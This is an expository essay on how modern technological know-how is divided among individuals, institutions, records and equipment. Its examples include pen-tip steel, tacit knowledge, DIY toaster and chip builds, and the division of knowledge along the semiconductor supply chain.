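# How Much of Modern Technology Is Held in Individual Heads, in Institutions and in Records

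## What it means for a technology to be known

Know-how is the ability to produce a thing or make it work, as opposed to knowing facts about it. Modern technology depends on far more know-how than one person could learn. This know-how has four carriers: people; firms and other institutions, through their working arrangements; records such as documents, drawings and data; and the equipment it is built into. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what kind of knowledge know-how is, while economists and researchers who study weapons programmes have asked how it passes from one person or country to another. The answers matter for estimating what a country loses when a factory closes and what survivors of a catastrophe could restore.

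### The carriers in a ballpoint pen

Even a ballpoint pen draws on all four. Its tip consists of a tiny ball and a steel socket that holds it. The socket is hard to make, though the ball is easy, according to Caixin Global's *China Steelmaker Finally Puts the Ball in Ballpoint Pen* (2017). Chinese factories then made around 38 billion pens a year, more than any other country's, but imported over 1,000 tons of socket steel annually, largely from Japan and Switzerland. In early 2016 Premier Li Keqiang asked publicly why one of the world's largest steelmaking countries had to import this steel. A year later the state-owned steelmaker Taiyuan Iron & Steel (TISCO) announced that it could make the steel itself.

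Wang Huimian, a senior engineer at TISCO with 26 years in development teams, told Yang and Sun (2017), in *The write stuff*, that the steel needs exact proportions of several trace elements and that small errors spoil the result. Wang's team took one idea from making dough. Ordinary additives come in lumps, and the team reasoned that finer ones would blend more evenly into liquid steel, as they do into flour.

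An institution holds know-how in the way its members work together, and it can keep it as individuals come and go. To make steel for pen tips, the steelmaker TISCO has to control the additives through rolling, wire-drawing and heat treatment, which no worker does alone. TISCO's *New stainless steel material for ball pen tips is successfully developed* also describes a joint project with pen manufacturers and research institutes, through which the company learned what the pen industry required of the material. A pen producer's laboratory then ran about 1,000 tests on the first batch of wire, and a pen with the new steel wrote continuously for 800 metres.

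Foreign producers kept their proportions secret, so TISCO lacked the most useful record and worked out its own proportions by experiment. It then wrote requirements for the wire's type, mechanical properties and surface quality, which became China's first industry standard for the material.

The Swiss firm Mikron builds machines that cut sockets from metal wire. One model has 24 workstations and up to 44 working units. A pen company that buys one gets a sequence of precise cuts that it did not have to work out itself. Mikron's *Ballpoint Pen Tip Manufacturing* puts the output of its machines at over 200 million tips a day, 95% of the world total. This figure comes from a sales page, but according to TISCO's account, China also imported its socket-making equipment for a long time. The 2017 breakthrough changed the steel but not the machines. Some equipment know-how has since developed in China.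 People's Daily Online's *Four in every 10 ballpoint pens in China come from one town* (2026) describes a firm in Fenshui, a town with nearly 900 pen makers and related companies, that tests tips on apparatus it developed in-house.

The pen story can overstate how hard the steel was to make. China Daily's *China to produce homegrown steel components for ballpoint pen tips* (2017) puts the import bill at 120 million yuan a year. Spread over 38 billion pens, that is about a third of a fen each (a fen is a hundredth of a yuan), so steelmakers had little to gain by trying. TISCO reports five years of research, but it sped up after Li's question and had its first good batch by September 2016. A second steelmaker, Shougang, announced the same success that December. Lack of interest probably caused some of the delay. But the steel also took many experiments to develop. TISCO counts about 100 in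 the last push, and its technological director spoke of thousands, perhaps over the whole project.

### Knowing that and knowing how

A specification might state that a wire must have a certain strength. Philosophers call knowing such a fact "knowing that" and being able to draw the wire "knowing how". In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argued that no amount of "knowing that" adds up to "knowing how".

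Ryle's best example is a chess lesson. A clever player tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim. The pupil can recite them all on demand but may still play badly, because playing well also takes seeing which maxim fits the position and how to apply it.

Teaching the pupil one more truth, about when each maxim applies, would not solve the problem. The pupil would have to apply that truth too, and could do so well or badly, so a further truth would be needed, and so on without end. Ryle compared this to a world in which nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money. At some point the pupil must have an ability that is not itself another fact.

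Ryle did see a use for written rules. The recipes in Mrs Beeton's Victorian cookery book help people learning to cook. But they describe what good cooks already do, and a chef's excellence is in the cooking. Ryle also separated the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession". Someone who can recite a table of road distances, but cannot use it to work out the distance between two towns on the same road, has only museum-possession of it. The same is true of a company with an archive of drawings that nobody on its staff can build from.

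Some philosophers reject the distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys the dispute, which Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened in 2001. They argue that knowing how to do something is knowing, of a certain way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. One difficulty is that a novice can watch a swimmer, be told truly that this is a way the novice could swim, and believe it, yet still be unable to swim. Defenders answer that the novice grasps this truth only by observation, while swimming takes a practical grasp of it. Critics suspect that this practical grasp already includes the know-how it is meant to explain.

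Carl Ginet also weakened Ryle's regress argument by observing that people turn a doorknob to leave a room without first contemplating any proposition about doorknobs. Using a fact therefore need not require a separate act of thought that could itself go wrong. The philosophical question remains open, but this report does not need to settle much of it. Both sides have to accept that a novice can have a true description of a method and still be unable to carry it out. Anyone who hopes to recover a technology from its manuals faces the same difficulty.

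### What people know and cannot tell

Ryle's chess master could put the maxims into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, asked in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) how much a skilled person is able to tell. His example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps the bicycle upright but cannot explain how, and may have an entirely wrong idea of how it is done. Polanyi wrote in a 1966 book that "we can know more than we can tell", a sentence people still quote.

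Polanyi argued that a person doing something skilful relies on many small movements and sensations while attending to the whole they make up. The person knows those particulars only through what they contribute, and turning to look at them spoils the performance, as when a batsman watches the bat and misses the ball. People can describe what they attend to, but they struggle or fail to describe the things they merely rely on. Polanyi called knowledge of those things tacit.

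Polanyi considered two objections. The first is that motion studies can pick out the muscular acts in a skill. Polanyi agreed, but replied that a cyclist can ride before anyone does such a study, and that a learner who has practised the separate acts must still find the knack of combining them. The second is that teachers do teach skills, so they must be conveying them. Polanyi answered that instruction always leaves a gap, which pupils close by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher never told them. On this view, textbook lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learnt to apply them at the bedside. Apprenticeship can pass on what words cannot. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes his remark that an apprentice picks up even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself".

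Writers on technology tend to use "tacit knowledge" more loosely. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a definition by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design, of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This includes both a workshop habit that nobody bothered to write down and a cyclist's balance, which nobody could write down in a form that would keep a beginner upright. The looser sense is the useful one for technology because either kind of knowledge disappears if the people who have it leave before anyone learns from them. The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by the reasons it stays unsaid.

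Codified knowledge, the counterpart of tacit knowledge, exists as text, drawings, formulas, data or software. Codification means turning know-how into records that others can use, as TISCO did with its wire standard. Codified knowledge is cheap to copy, but it depends on tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that instructions are never complete because spelling out everything for every technique would cost too much, so judgement and dexterity have to supply the rest.

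### Why there is no percentage

No percentage can express how much of modern technology is in people's heads, even with better data.

It is hard to measure how much of a technology is known, partly because there is no common unit. Standards are measured in pages, databases in bytes and engineers' experience in years, and nobody has a way to convert one into another, such as Wang's 26 years into pages. Know-how also comes in degrees. Ryle emphasized this in later work, arguing that a person can partly know how to do something but cannot partly know a fact. Even a simple count of skills would therefore need a rule for people who are half-trained.

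Codification makes it harder to measure how much knowledge is held in heads, because it lowers the apparent share without changing anyone's abilities. When TISCO drew up its standard, the stock of records grew but the engineers knew the same things as before, so the percentage held in heads would have appeared to fall.

The deeper obstacle to dividing a technology among people, institutions and records is that they are complements, meaning that each is worth much less without the others. Suppose a plant makes 100 units a day with a manual and an operator who can apply it, and nothing if either is missing. Removing the manual cuts output by 100 units, so the manual seems to account for all of it. The same is true of the operator, so the two shares add up to 200 percent.

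If a furnace's settings are in both a logbook and the operator's memory, losing either copy has no effect. By the same reckoning, each copy accounts for zero, although losing both would stop the furnace. One could agree to split the credit evenly in such cases, but the resulting figure would depend on that agreement. More of one carrier also does not make up for a shortage of another. Extra manuals, for example, do little for a plant with nobody to read them. Ide's model depends on the fact that expertise is tied to the person who has it, so the expert's time limits how far it spreads.

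### Two questions that can be answered

The removal test identifies what would stop working if one carrier disappeared while the other three stayed in place. The rebuild test identifies what people could restore from one carrier alone. Neither test requires measuring know-how in units, because each depends on whether something works.

Karl Popper (1968) proposed a forerunner of the second in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*. He imagined that all machines and tools were destroyed, and everything people had learned about using them was lost, but libraries and the capacity to learn from them survived. He thought that after much suffering "our world may get going again". In another version the libraries are destroyed too, and civilisation does not re-emerge for many millennia.

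Popper wanted to show that the contents of books exist independently of any mind, so that a book holds knowledge even if nobody ever reads it. One can accept this and still doubt his first thought experiment. It assumes that survivors with no practical skill could regain it from books, which is the step that Ryle's chess pupil fails to make. Popper gives no argument that they could, only the word "clearly". The contrast between the two versions is more convincing, because even if books cannot restore skills, survivors without libraries would have to rediscover the facts as well as the skills.

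For the pen, the result depends on which carrier is tested and on whether the test is removal or rebuilding. Removing Mikron's machines would stop nearly all the world's tip production at once, if the company's figure is right. Removing TISCO's wire standard would probably stop nothing, since the steelworks made good wire before the standard was approved. The standard would not help much in a rebuild either, because it sets out the properties the wire must have but not how to achieve them. The steel project was itself a partial rebuild. It lacked the foreign recipe but had experienced engineers, a working steel plant and a customer's laboratory, and by TISCO's account it took five years.

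The results of both tests depend on how much time passes. A factory that loses its engineers may run for months on its existing equipment and routines, then stop at the first unfamiliar fault.

The following sections apply the removal test to firms and countries that lost or moved one carrier without the others. They apply the rebuild test to what survivors of a catastrophe could restore and how many survivors that would take.

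## How much of a technology one person can know

Whether survivors could rebuild a technology depends partly on how much each of them can know. The popular view is that one person can know very little. Writers have claimed since the 1950s that no single person knows how to make even a pencil, and they now say the same about the smartphone.

### From the pencil to the smartphone

*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) made famous the claim that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knows how to make a pencil. Leonard Read, who ran a free-market organisation called the Foundation for Economic Education, wrote it as a pencil's account of its own family history. The narrator is a Mongol 482, a brand of the Eberhard Faber company. American factories then made about one and a half billion pencils a year.

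Read supported this with a long list of ingredients and steps. A mill in San Leandro, California, cuts cedar into slats less than a quarter of an inch thick, then dries and tints them. In the pencil factory, one machine cuts eight grooves in each slat, and another lays leads in every other slat, adds glue and puts a second slat on top. The lead is a mixture of Ceylon graphite, Mississippi clay and chemically treated animal fat, baked for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. Read also included the people who make the loggers' saws, the lighthouse keepers who guide the graphite ships and the pickers of the loggers' coffee, though he expected readers to object to the coffee pickers.

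The economist Milton Friedman retold Read's pencil story in his 1980 television series *Free to Choose*. Read had written about knowing how to make a pencil, but The New Inquiry's *Milton Friedman’s Pencil* quotes Friedman as saying that nobody in the world "could make this pencil". A person might know every step and still lack the mine, the kiln and the time. In *Introduction*, a preface to Read's essay, Friedman (1999) wrote that he liked how it showed strangers cooperating with nobody giving them orders, and prices passing on information scattered among them.

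Later writers made the argument with more complicated objects. In *When ideas have sex*, Ridley (2010) held up a stone hand axe beside a computer mouse of the same size. He argued that the man who made the axe knew how to make it, but nobody knows how to make the mouse, because the company's president knows only how to run a company and the assembly worker cannot drill for the oil that becomes the plastic. Williamson (2013), in *Nobody knows how to make a pencil, or a health-care system*, extended the point to mobile phones and called it a paradox that "we" know how to make things that none of us knows how to make. Apfelthaler (2025), in *A more modern take on Leonard Read's prized essay*, rewrote Read's essay with an iPhone as narrator. Reed (2025), in *I, Smartphone*, counted more than sixty materials in a phone and told readers they could not make one "if you lived a thousand years".

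Most of these writers were arguing for free markets, which is a separate matter. The Dish's *Putting A Pencil Together* (2011) reports the economist Dani Rodrik's objection that most pencils now come from China, where state-owned firms made the first investments in technology and in training workers. His objection is about who brought the know-how together, and it doesn't contradict the claim that the know-how is spread over many people. The steelmaker TISCO's work on pen-tip steel, which sped up after a premier complained publicly, is a small example that supports his point.

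### What the claim can mean

"Nobody knows how to make a smartphone" can mean at least three things: that nobody knows every operation involved, that nobody could make one alone from raw materials, or that nobody understands the whole design even in outline. The essays switch between these claims, only some of which are true.

Nobody knows every operation, but how much that matters depends on which operations count as part of making the thing. If the coffee pickers' work counts, nobody has ever known how to make anything. Even an axe maker who ate food someone else had gathered would not have known how to make an axe, and Ridley's contrast between the axe and the mouse would disappear. If only the work inside the factory counts, the claim that nobody knows how to make a pencil becomes doubtful, because a works manager with a long career could well have learned every step.

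No one person can know all of the technology in a smartphone. Even the design of a single chip is too much for one engineer. A column in IEEE Spectrum, first printed as *Other People's Knowledge*, describes a young engineer whose prototype contained a chip with more than 2 billion transistors. He had used blocks of circuitry that other people had designed earlier, and software that applied design rules many engineers had worked out over the years. The columnist called these rules "intricacies none of them know except collectively". Some of the know-how behind the chip was therefore in the engineer's tools.

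Whether one person could make something alone from raw materials depends on how good it has to be. A patient person could make a crude pencil by digging up graphite and binding it between two strips of wood, though it would not match a factory-made one such as the Mongol 482. A phone has no such crude version, because it has to exchange signals with a network that other people built to exact standards, which it cannot do without chips.

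Some engineers understand the whole design of a phone in outline. The columnist in *IEEE Spectrum* advises engineers to know something about every layer of a system, a good deal about their own layer and even more about a niche within it. An engineer who follows that advice can explain what the battery, screen, processor and radio do and how a call gets from one phone to another. Apfelthaler's "iPhone" says that no one can "fully comprehend" how it came into being, which is true only because of the word "fully". But knowing the outline does not enable anyone to build a phone, just as knowing all the maxims of chess did not enable Ryle's pupil to play well.

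### A toaster, some chips and a phone

Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, tried to make an electric toaster from scratch. His rules, listed in Usborne's *How to make a toaster*, were that the toaster had to look and work like a shop model and that he had to do everything himself, starting from raw materials. The shop model cost £3.94 and came apart into 404 pieces. Thwaites cut its materials down to five: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.

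In *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites describes smelting metal for it himself. A professor at the Royal School of Mines explained steelmaking to him, and he took a suitcase of ore home from an old mine in Gloucestershire. He called university metallurgy textbooks "completely useless" because they are no help to someone without a smelting plant. The first metallurgy textbook written in the West was more useful, and he copied a furnace from one of its woodcuts, using a chimney pot, a dustbin and a leaf blower. After a day and half a night of smelting, he had a lump that shattered when he hammered it. He then found a patent for industrial microwave furnaces and finished the job in kitchen microwaves, wrecking three of them. Thwaites concluded that anyone working on a small scale has to use old methods, and that the smaller the scale, the older the methods must be.

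He kept to his rules for copper, which he extracted from the water of an Anglesey mine, and for mica, which he cut out of Scottish rock with a penknife. He could not do so for plastic or nickel. BP would not give him a jug of crude oil, and snails ate the plastic he made from potato starch, so he melted down scrap plastic, including an old baby seat. He got his nickel by melting Canadian coins from eBay.

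According to Ohio State University, the project took nine months and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price. The finished toaster had 28 parts. Thwaites connected it to the mains without insulation on the wires, and the heating element melted. He said in his talk that it toasted for about five seconds, but he told Usborne that it worked for half a second and that he could find no crispness in the bread.

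The Marginalian (2011) called Thwaites's toaster both a counterexample to the writer Kevin Kelly's view that nobody could make a modern machine from scratch and an illustration of it. It looks much more like an illustration. Thwaites had professors to consult, a library, mains electricity and other people's microwaves, but he made 7 percent of the parts, and the toaster made no toast. He learned the principle behind each material within months, so his failure does not show that the knowledge was out of reach. He lacked practice and proper equipment.

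Sam Zeloof, who began with better materials, set out as a teenager to make integrated circuits in his parents' garage in New Jersey. In an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *High school student built chip fab in his garage* (2017), he said he read old books and patents because newer books explain processes that need very expensive equipment. Thwaites had found the same with furnaces. According to Hackaday's *Of Roach Killer and Rust Remover* (2018), the workshop seemed to contain none of the necessary equipment in 2016, and Zeloof bought most of it cheaply on eBay. He got an electron microscope for under $2,500.

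Zeloof's first chip, in 2018, was an amplifier with six transistors. Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021) describes his second, for which he changed the material of the gate, the part that switches a transistor on and off, from aluminium to polysilicon, a form of silicon made up of many small crystals. Depositing polysilicon usually requires silane, a toxic and explosive gas. In downes.ca's *Homemade 1000+ transistor array chip*, Zeloof explained that he avoided this step by buying wafers already coated with polysilicon, at $45 for 25. The wafers also came with the gate oxide, an insulating film about 10 nanometres thick, which he called the most fragile layer in the process. A factory had therefore already done some of the most delicate work, as well as growing the pure silicon underneath.

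Zeloof made 15 of these chips. At least one worked completely, and in at least two more about 80 percent of the transistors worked. He used the same technology as Intel's first processor, which had 2,200 transistors. The chip in the *IEEE Spectrum* column had 20 million times as many transistors as his.

Hobbyists have since gone further. Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom* describes how a video maker who calls himself Dr. Semiconductor made working computer memory cells in 2026, in a shed he had converted into a clean room. The cells are too small for him to wire up, so he tested them with fine probes. They also lose their charge quickly and need refreshing every 2 milliseconds, compared with about 64 for commercial memory, according to SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home*.

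Scotty Allen, an American engineer who had worked at Google, is the only one of these builders who made something a shop might sell. Strange Parts' *How I Made My Own iPhone* describes how he assembled a working iPhone 6S from parts he bought in the phone markets of Shenzhen, China. The work took one to two months and the parts cost about $300, according to Popular Science's *How hacker in China built his own iPhone from scratch*. The Next Web (2017) adds that he spent well over $1,000 on tools and components he never used. Allen said that it was not very hard and that the biggest barrier was language.

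Every component of Allen's phone was ready-made. *Westerner Builds iPhone from Parts in the Shenzhen, China Marketplace* (Make:, 2017) defends him but notes that some viewers complained he had not even put the chips on the main circuit board himself. He also had a lot of help, and he told BuzzFeed News, in *This Guy Built A Working iPhone Out Of $300 In Spare Parts*, that he doubted he could have done it the same way outside Shenzhen. He learned how to do the final assembly and where to find the people who know the rest.

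Builders who started later in the production chain came closer to a commercial product. Thwaites started from rock, Zeloof from coated wafers, and Allen from finished modules whose makers had already agreed on interfaces, the specifications for how parts fit together. Nobody has made a phone starting from rock, and Thwaites's toaster suggests that an attempt would go badly.

### How people misjudge what they understand

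These builders discovered what they did not know by trying to make something. People who have never tried tend to overrate their understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, measured this in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet. The participants rated themselves lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work. They also answered a question that tested their understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Rozenblit and Keil named the overrating the illusion of explanatory depth.

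The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, including facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking. People seem to have a fair idea of whether they can bake biscuits, but they are worse at judging whether they can explain a lock, perhaps because seeing its parts and using it every day without trouble feels like understanding it.

Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's understanding of bicycles in *The science of cycology* (2006) by asking them to add the missing frame, pedals and chain to a sketch. Many ran the chain around both wheels, or joined the two wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible. Cyclists made fewer of these mistakes but still made some, and so did people who had a real bicycle in front of them. Polanyi observed that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance, and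 Lawson found that some riders also don't know where the chain goes.

A later test supports the basic finding, though with policies instead of machines. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated earlier experiments in which people became more politically moderate after trying to explain how a policy would work. Their participants did not become more moderate, but they did report understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them.

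A survey that asks engineers whether they understand a system will probably overestimate what a country or company still knows how to do, especially if the engineers use the system daily and have never had to rebuild it. Asking them to write out the steps is more reliable, and having them build the system is more reliable still.

### The burden of knowledge

If the time a person has for learning stays roughly fixed while knowledge grows, each person ends up with a smaller share of it. The economist Benjamin Jones worked out what this should mean for inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). New inventors have to learn earlier discoveries before they can add to them. They can study for longer, or learn a narrower field and work with people who know the neighbouring ones.

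Jones found both responses in American patent records from the late twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17 percent per decade. Over a working life of 45 years, those rates would raise the age at first patent by nearly three years and double the size of the average team. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields. Satell (2015), in *The Open Economy*, cites a report in *Nature* that the average scientific paper has four times as many authors as in 1950.

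Teams could also have grown because communication became cheaper, laboratories expanded and customs about whom to credit changed. Jones partly answers this by showing that teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where new patents built on more earlier work, a pattern that cheaper communication would not obviously produce. The age of first invention hardly differed between fields, so inventors in those fields seem to have coped mainly by specialising rather than by training longer.

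Jones's figures describe people at the frontier, who have to know enough to improve on existing technology. Keeping an old technology going requires less knowledge. Zeloof, for example, could make 1970s-style transistors in a garage because he did not have to invent them.

In *Why Information Grows* (2015), the physicist César Hidalgo calls the most knowledge and know-how that one person can accumulate a personbyte. A product that requires more than one personbyte needs a team, and the team has to include the right people and keep them working together. Firms have limits too. BusinessDay's *Teamwork gives us added personbyte* gives the example of a laptop. Different firms work on the processor, keyboard, hard drive and operating system, and no organisation has the skills to build every part.

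The personbyte is a useful idea, but nobody has worked out how many personbytes a phone takes. There is no obvious way to do so, for the same reasons that there is no percentage for the share of technology held in heads. Hidalgo's 2025 book, *The Infinite Alphabet*, puts more weight on differences between kinds of knowledge. It compares knowledge to an alphabet that keeps gaining letters, none of which can stand in for another. On that view, a country with a thousand personbytes of metallurgy still cannot make a battery, so counting the separate skills a technology needs makes more sense than adding up their total size.

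### How many heads a thousand specialities need

In this section, a speciality is a body of know-how that takes years to learn and that production cannot do without, and a holder is a living person who has mastered one. A rough calculation gives the smallest number of people who could hold a technology between them. It assumes that a career lasts 45 years at 2,000 hours a year, or 90,000 hours, that the technology needs 1,000 specialities, and that each takes either 5,000 or 10,000 hours to master (two and a half or five years of full-time work).

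| Hours to master one speciality | Specialities in one career | People needed for 1,000 specialities | People needed if only half of each career goes to learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 18 | 56 | 112 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 112 | 250 |

The third column gives minimum figures, assuming that people learn until the day they retire and never make anything or teach anyone. The last column is a little more realistic, and it counts only whole specialities. Each speciality still has just one holder, so if one person died, several specialities would be lost. Giving every speciality a second holder doubles all the figures.

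With the same inputs, one person working 2,000 hours a year for Reed's thousand years could master 400 specialities at 5,000 hours each, and would need 2,500 years to master every speciality. Reed is right on these assumptions, although he gives no calculation for his figure.

The number of specialities is the least certain input, since nobody has counted them for a phone. Reed's method would give a very large number. He describes the miners, chemists, drivers and toolmakers behind lithium, then multiplies by 59 to cover the other materials. That counts the same skills many times over, because a driver who can haul lithium ore can haul copper ore. Many specialities also share a foundation, so a chemist who has mastered one kind of refining will learn a second in fewer hours than a beginner would. But if a phone took 10,000 specialities instead of 1,000, the minimum number of people, at 5,000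 hours per speciality, would rise to 556.

Cowen and Tabarrok give a far bigger number in an economics textbook, where they write that a modern economy uses many millions of times more knowledge than one brain could contain. Their figure covers the whole economy, including what every shopkeeper knows about the neighbourhood's customers and what every farmer knows about a particular field. There could easily be millions of such pieces of knowledge, but most are quick to acquire and matter only locally, so someone rebuilding chip production could do without them. The figure would be hard to believe if it counted only specialities that take years to learn and are needed for production, because at 18 per person even one million brains would have room for 18 million.

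The figures of 5,000 and 10,000 hours are also guesses, but the builders' experience makes much lower figures unlikely. Nine months of full-time work is about 1,500 hours. If Thwaites spent that long on his five materials, he averaged 300 hours on each, and none came near shop quality. Zeloof needed about three years, alongside his studies, to get from his first chip to reliable transistors of a 1970s type, even though he bought the coated wafers.

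The estimate of a few hundred people does not depend on the size of the industry. Labour grows with output, but the amount there is to know depends on the design and the method. Reed puts production at about a billion smartphones a year. If each phone took only one hour of human work, from the mine to the shop, that would be a billion hours, or half a million people working full time. Making only a thousand phones a year would take a thousand hours, half a year's work for one person, but would require the same number of specialities.

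Most of those half a million people would have the same know-how as thousands of others. If 5,000 people in a plant do the same assembly job, they all have the same skill, and the plant needs that many because each person can finish only so many phones a day. Know-how is not limited in this way. Once an engineer works out the right temperature for a furnace, the plant can use it for every batch until something in the process changes.

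For the same reason, the 56 people in the table could not run the industry they had learned. A person with 18 specialities can practise only one at a time, and a 2,000-hour year split evenly leaves 111 hours for each, under three weeks. People also get worse at what they rarely do. A furnace that runs continuously needs day and night crews. Some equipment cannot work at a tiny scale, which is why Thwaites had to go back to a method shown in a woodcut. Someone also has to grow the food. Estimates of the minimum population for a technology are therefore far higher than the number of people who could hold the knowledge.

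## How supply chains divide knowledge

A few hundred people might be able to hold the know-how behind a complex product, but in practice it is spread among people at thousands of separate firms, most of whom have never heard of one another. Their work still fits together because each firm has to learn only a little of what the others know. It learns part of that from prices and much of the rest from written specifications.

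### What people can learn from a price

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues against central planning and explains the role of prices. Hayek accepted that a planner might gather scientific knowledge by appointing good experts. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipping agent knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is coming free. A planning office could not collect such facts before they went out of date, so Hayek wanted the people who have them to make the decisions.

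Those people also need to know how their decisions affect everyone else, and Hayek thought they could learn this from prices. In his example, if a mine fails or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Users cut back, and some switch to a substitute. That raises the substitute's price, so the people who already used it also use less. Hardly any of them know why tin became more expensive, and they do not need to.

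A product's price carries no information about how to make it. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips, costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Anyone can conclude from that figure that a second supplier would find customers, but nobody can learn from it how to polish the machine's mirrors. This limits what Friedman could claim for prices in his preface to the pencil essay, since people can learn from prices that graphite is scarce, but not how to bake it into a pencil lead. It is no objection to Hayek, who was explaining how people share out goods that somebody can already make.

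A price also helps a buyer only if someone is willing to sell. ASML, the Dutch company that makes every commercial EUV machine, told Reuters that it had never sold one to a customer in China, so Chinese chipmakers cannot get one at any price. A buyer also cannot tell from a low price that a supply is fragile. In 2011 an earthquake in Japan stopped the only factory that made Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint sparkle. Several carmakers depended on the factory, and Ford had to stop taking orders for some black and red vehicles.

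### What an interface leaves out

Prices work well for tin because one ingot is much like another. A firm that wants a part for its own product has to describe the part, usually by agreeing on an interface with the supplier. Neither firm then needs to know how the other's product works inside. A company that makes phone chargers, for example, has to know the shape of the socket, the voltages the phone accepts and the signals that select a voltage, but not the chemistry of the battery.

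*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), by the computer scientist David Parnas, explains why it helps to leave things out. Parnas took a small program that makes an index of titles, in which each title appears once under each of its words, and divided it into modules, or self-contained parts, in two ways. The obvious way followed the order of the work, with one module to read the titles, another to make the rotated versions, another to sort them and another to print the result. But these modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, so if someone decides to store the titles differently, almost every programmer has to rewrite something.

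In Parnas's other version, a single module handles storage, and the rest fetch characters from it through a short list of agreed commands. Changing how titles are stored then means changing only that module. Parnas advised designers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to confine each one to its own module.

Dividing a product into modules reduces how much each engineer has to think about. If a product has 1,000 parts and any two of them might affect each other, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. If the parts are grouped into ten modules of 100, with one agreed interface between each pair of modules, an engineer responsible for one module has 4,950 pairs inside it and nine interfaces with other modules to consider, about a hundredth of the original number. Each of the ten teams can then learn a different body of know-how. Each supplier can also improve the inside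 of its module without asking anyone, and can keep its methods from competitors.

This calculation assumes that the interfaces cover everything that matters, and somebody has to understand the whole product well enough to decide what they should cover. If a chip's specification gives its size and speed but not its heat output, a phone built around it may get too hot to hold.

Firms tend to divide work between them at the points where specifications are easiest to write. *Problem solving and the co-ordination of innovative activities* (Brusoni and Pavitt, 2003) quotes Timothy Sturgeon's work on electronics manufacturers, which found that firms pass codified information to each other but rely on tacit knowledge internally. The paper also shows that firms were already dividing work this way in the nineteenth century, when specialists began building machines to bore the accurate holes that both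 gunsmiths and sewing-machine makers needed. Because these specialists learned from many customers, their machines became better than any that a single gunmaker could have built.

### A smartphone chip from brand to chemical supplier

Some phone brands design their own processors, while many others buy them from specialist chip designers such as Qualcomm or MediaTek. The economist John Kay notes in Economics Observatory's *The hollow corporation* that Apple designs its products in California but leaves manufacturing to businesses like Foxconn, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its processors for Mac computers. TSMC also makes the iPhone's processors.

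A phone brand that has another company design its chip gives the designer a specification: the chip's speed, the power it may draw, the mobile networks it must work with, its cost and the date it has to be ready. The brand gets sample chips, a data sheet and the software that lets the phone's operating system control the chip. The designer does not share the circuit design, and the brand keeps to itself most of what it knows about its customers and its plans for later phones.

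The designer's engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a programming language made for hardware. Software from another firm, usually Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, turns that description into billions of transistors, arranges them and checks that signals arrive on time. The engineers get the program and its manuals but not its source code, so they cannot see exactly how it chooses an arrangement. If the program fails on a particular circuit, the designer has to send the software firm an example that reproduces the fault, and has good reason to send the smallest piece of circuit that will do so.

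A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, and checking a design requires some knowledge of the factory that will make the chip. TSMC, the largest foundry, gives its customers a package of files called a process design kit. The kit contains design rules, such as the narrowest wire the factory can make and the smallest gap it can leave between two wires. It also contains mathematical models of how the transistors behave, which the foundry's engineers fit to measurements on test wafers. Firms that write chip-design software get the same information early so that their programs can apply the rules automatically. The kit leaves out most of the temperatures, gases and timings used to make the transistors, and it also omits what the foundry tried before it settled on each rule.

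The designer sends back a layout, a file of the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry has to reproduce these shapes exactly but does not need to know what the circuit computes.

Manufacturing then produces test data that both firms need. The foundry measures small test structures on the wafers and reports whether they fall within agreed limits, while the designer's own tests show which finished chips work. If many fail, the cause could be the designer's layout or the foundry's process, and each firm understands only its own part. They have to share more information than usual, such as maps of where the failed chips lie on the wafer, and their engineers have to work on the problem together. Afterwards the foundry may add a design rule that lets later customers avoid the fault without knowing about it.

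The foundry does not know how to build its most important machines. A lithography machine uses light to project the design of one layer from a plate, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The foundry specifies how fine the pattern must be, how precisely each layer must line up with the one below, and how many wafers the machine must print per hour. ASML delivers the machine, shows that it meets those requirements and provides engineers to maintain it. The engineers therefore bring much of the know-how at this handover with them. ASML keeps its designs, and the foundry keeps its exposure settings and the order of its steps.

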